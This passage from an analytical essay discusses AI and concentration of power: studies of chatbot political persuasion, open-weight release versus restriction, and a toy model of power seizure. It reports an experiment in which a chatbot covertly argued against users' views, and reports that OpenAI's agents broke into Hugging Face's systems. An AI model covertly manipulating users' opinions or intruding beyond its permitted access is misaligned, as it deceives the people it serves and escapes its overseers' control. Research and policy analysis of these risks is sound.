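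The rule may delay China's next advance in hacking or weapons design. But it cannot remove models that people have already downloaded, so it will do little to stop surveillance with them.

### Whether chatbot companies could steer opinion

A company might gain political influence by using its chatbot to change what people think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The AI raised their agreement by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of preparation, and four of them were world champions.

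The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

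Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways that persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Wealthy campaigns could buy better models than their opponents can, or developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. The second danger would remain even if every campaign had access to the same models. Persuasive AI could also have the opposite effect by helping small charities and activists compete with richer organisations.

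Some companies' AI models are already more politically persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

Participants in such experiments have agreed to a long discussion, but a company that wanted to influence its ordinary users would probably have to do it without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an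 ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to sit through an argument.

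A shift of 1 point would rarely decide a vote. Suppose 30 per cent of voters use one company's chatbot, half of them oppose a proposal, and covert arguments change the minds of 1 per cent of those opponents. Support would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 percentage points, and the margin would change by 0.3 points. But a company could keep trying for years, and an eight-week experiment cannot show whether the effect would build up or how likely users would be to notice.

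Campaigns have also struggled to get people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which would be 1,700 to 3,400 people out of a million voters. The paper also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, since many other things affect elections and the advertising may have prevented an even worse result.

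These findings concern conversations and advertisements. A company that runs a social network could influence people more by using AI to choose which posts they see, because users would not have to agree to a discussion or even know the company had an opinion.

### Spreading powerful AI or restricting it

Publishing powerful models is one answer to concentration, because then nobody has sole use of them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, argues that openness helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for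 example, cannot change its methods within a week as a criminal gang can.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor its use, ban an attacker or withdraw it. AISI points out that users can also remove its safeguards.

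A simple model shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, such as a devastating cyberattack, and a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. Each of the other holders independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping an attempt to seize power, but none can stop a disaster. With *n* holders:

- chance of a disaster = 1 − 0.999^*n*
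- chance that someone seizes power = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5^(*n*−1))^*n*

| Holders | Chance of a disaster | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 0 |

With these invented numbers, sharing AI among ten holders removes most of the risk that someone seizes power, and sharing it more widely mainly adds attackers. That result favours the proposal by Davidson and colleagues to give several bodies access to the most capable systems without publishing them. Delangue would object that the model leaves out the benefit of extra defenders. If defenders could stop most attacks, wide release would look much safer.

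The holders also have to be independent. Ten American companies might check one another, but they would be a poor check on the US government if it could shut down any of their models by sending a letter. Sharing models with courts, legislatures and other countries would help more, but each new holder would give thieves another target.

Restricting future models would do little to limit surveillance, because models good enough for much of it are already public. Restrictions make more sense for hacking and weapons, where even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. But The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not so far cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The framework therefore applies to the companies that are easiest to control.

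### From market share to political power

Economic concentration, in which a few companies sell most of a product, does not always go together with political power. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world in June 2026, but it could not keep them running when the government objected. A secret police force can have great power over people while using a free model and selling nothing.

Evidence that control of AI brings political power would include a company getting a law changed by threatening to withhold its AI, or a country with no frontier developer making political concessions in return for access. Lutnick's list of trusted organisations suggests how a government could use access as a reward, but evidence would still be needed that an organisation changed its behaviour to get on the list. Large spending on data centres or lobbying would not be enough, because companies often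 spend money on politics without getting what they want.

The next time a company or government cuts off access to a leading model, researchers could study what happens to the organisations and countries that lose it. If they switched to other models within weeks and carried on much as before, the quick spread of AI that Patel expects would matter more than who owns the best system. If they lost contests they would otherwise have won, or changed their policies to regain access, Davidson and colleagues would have good reason to fear a single holder of the best system.
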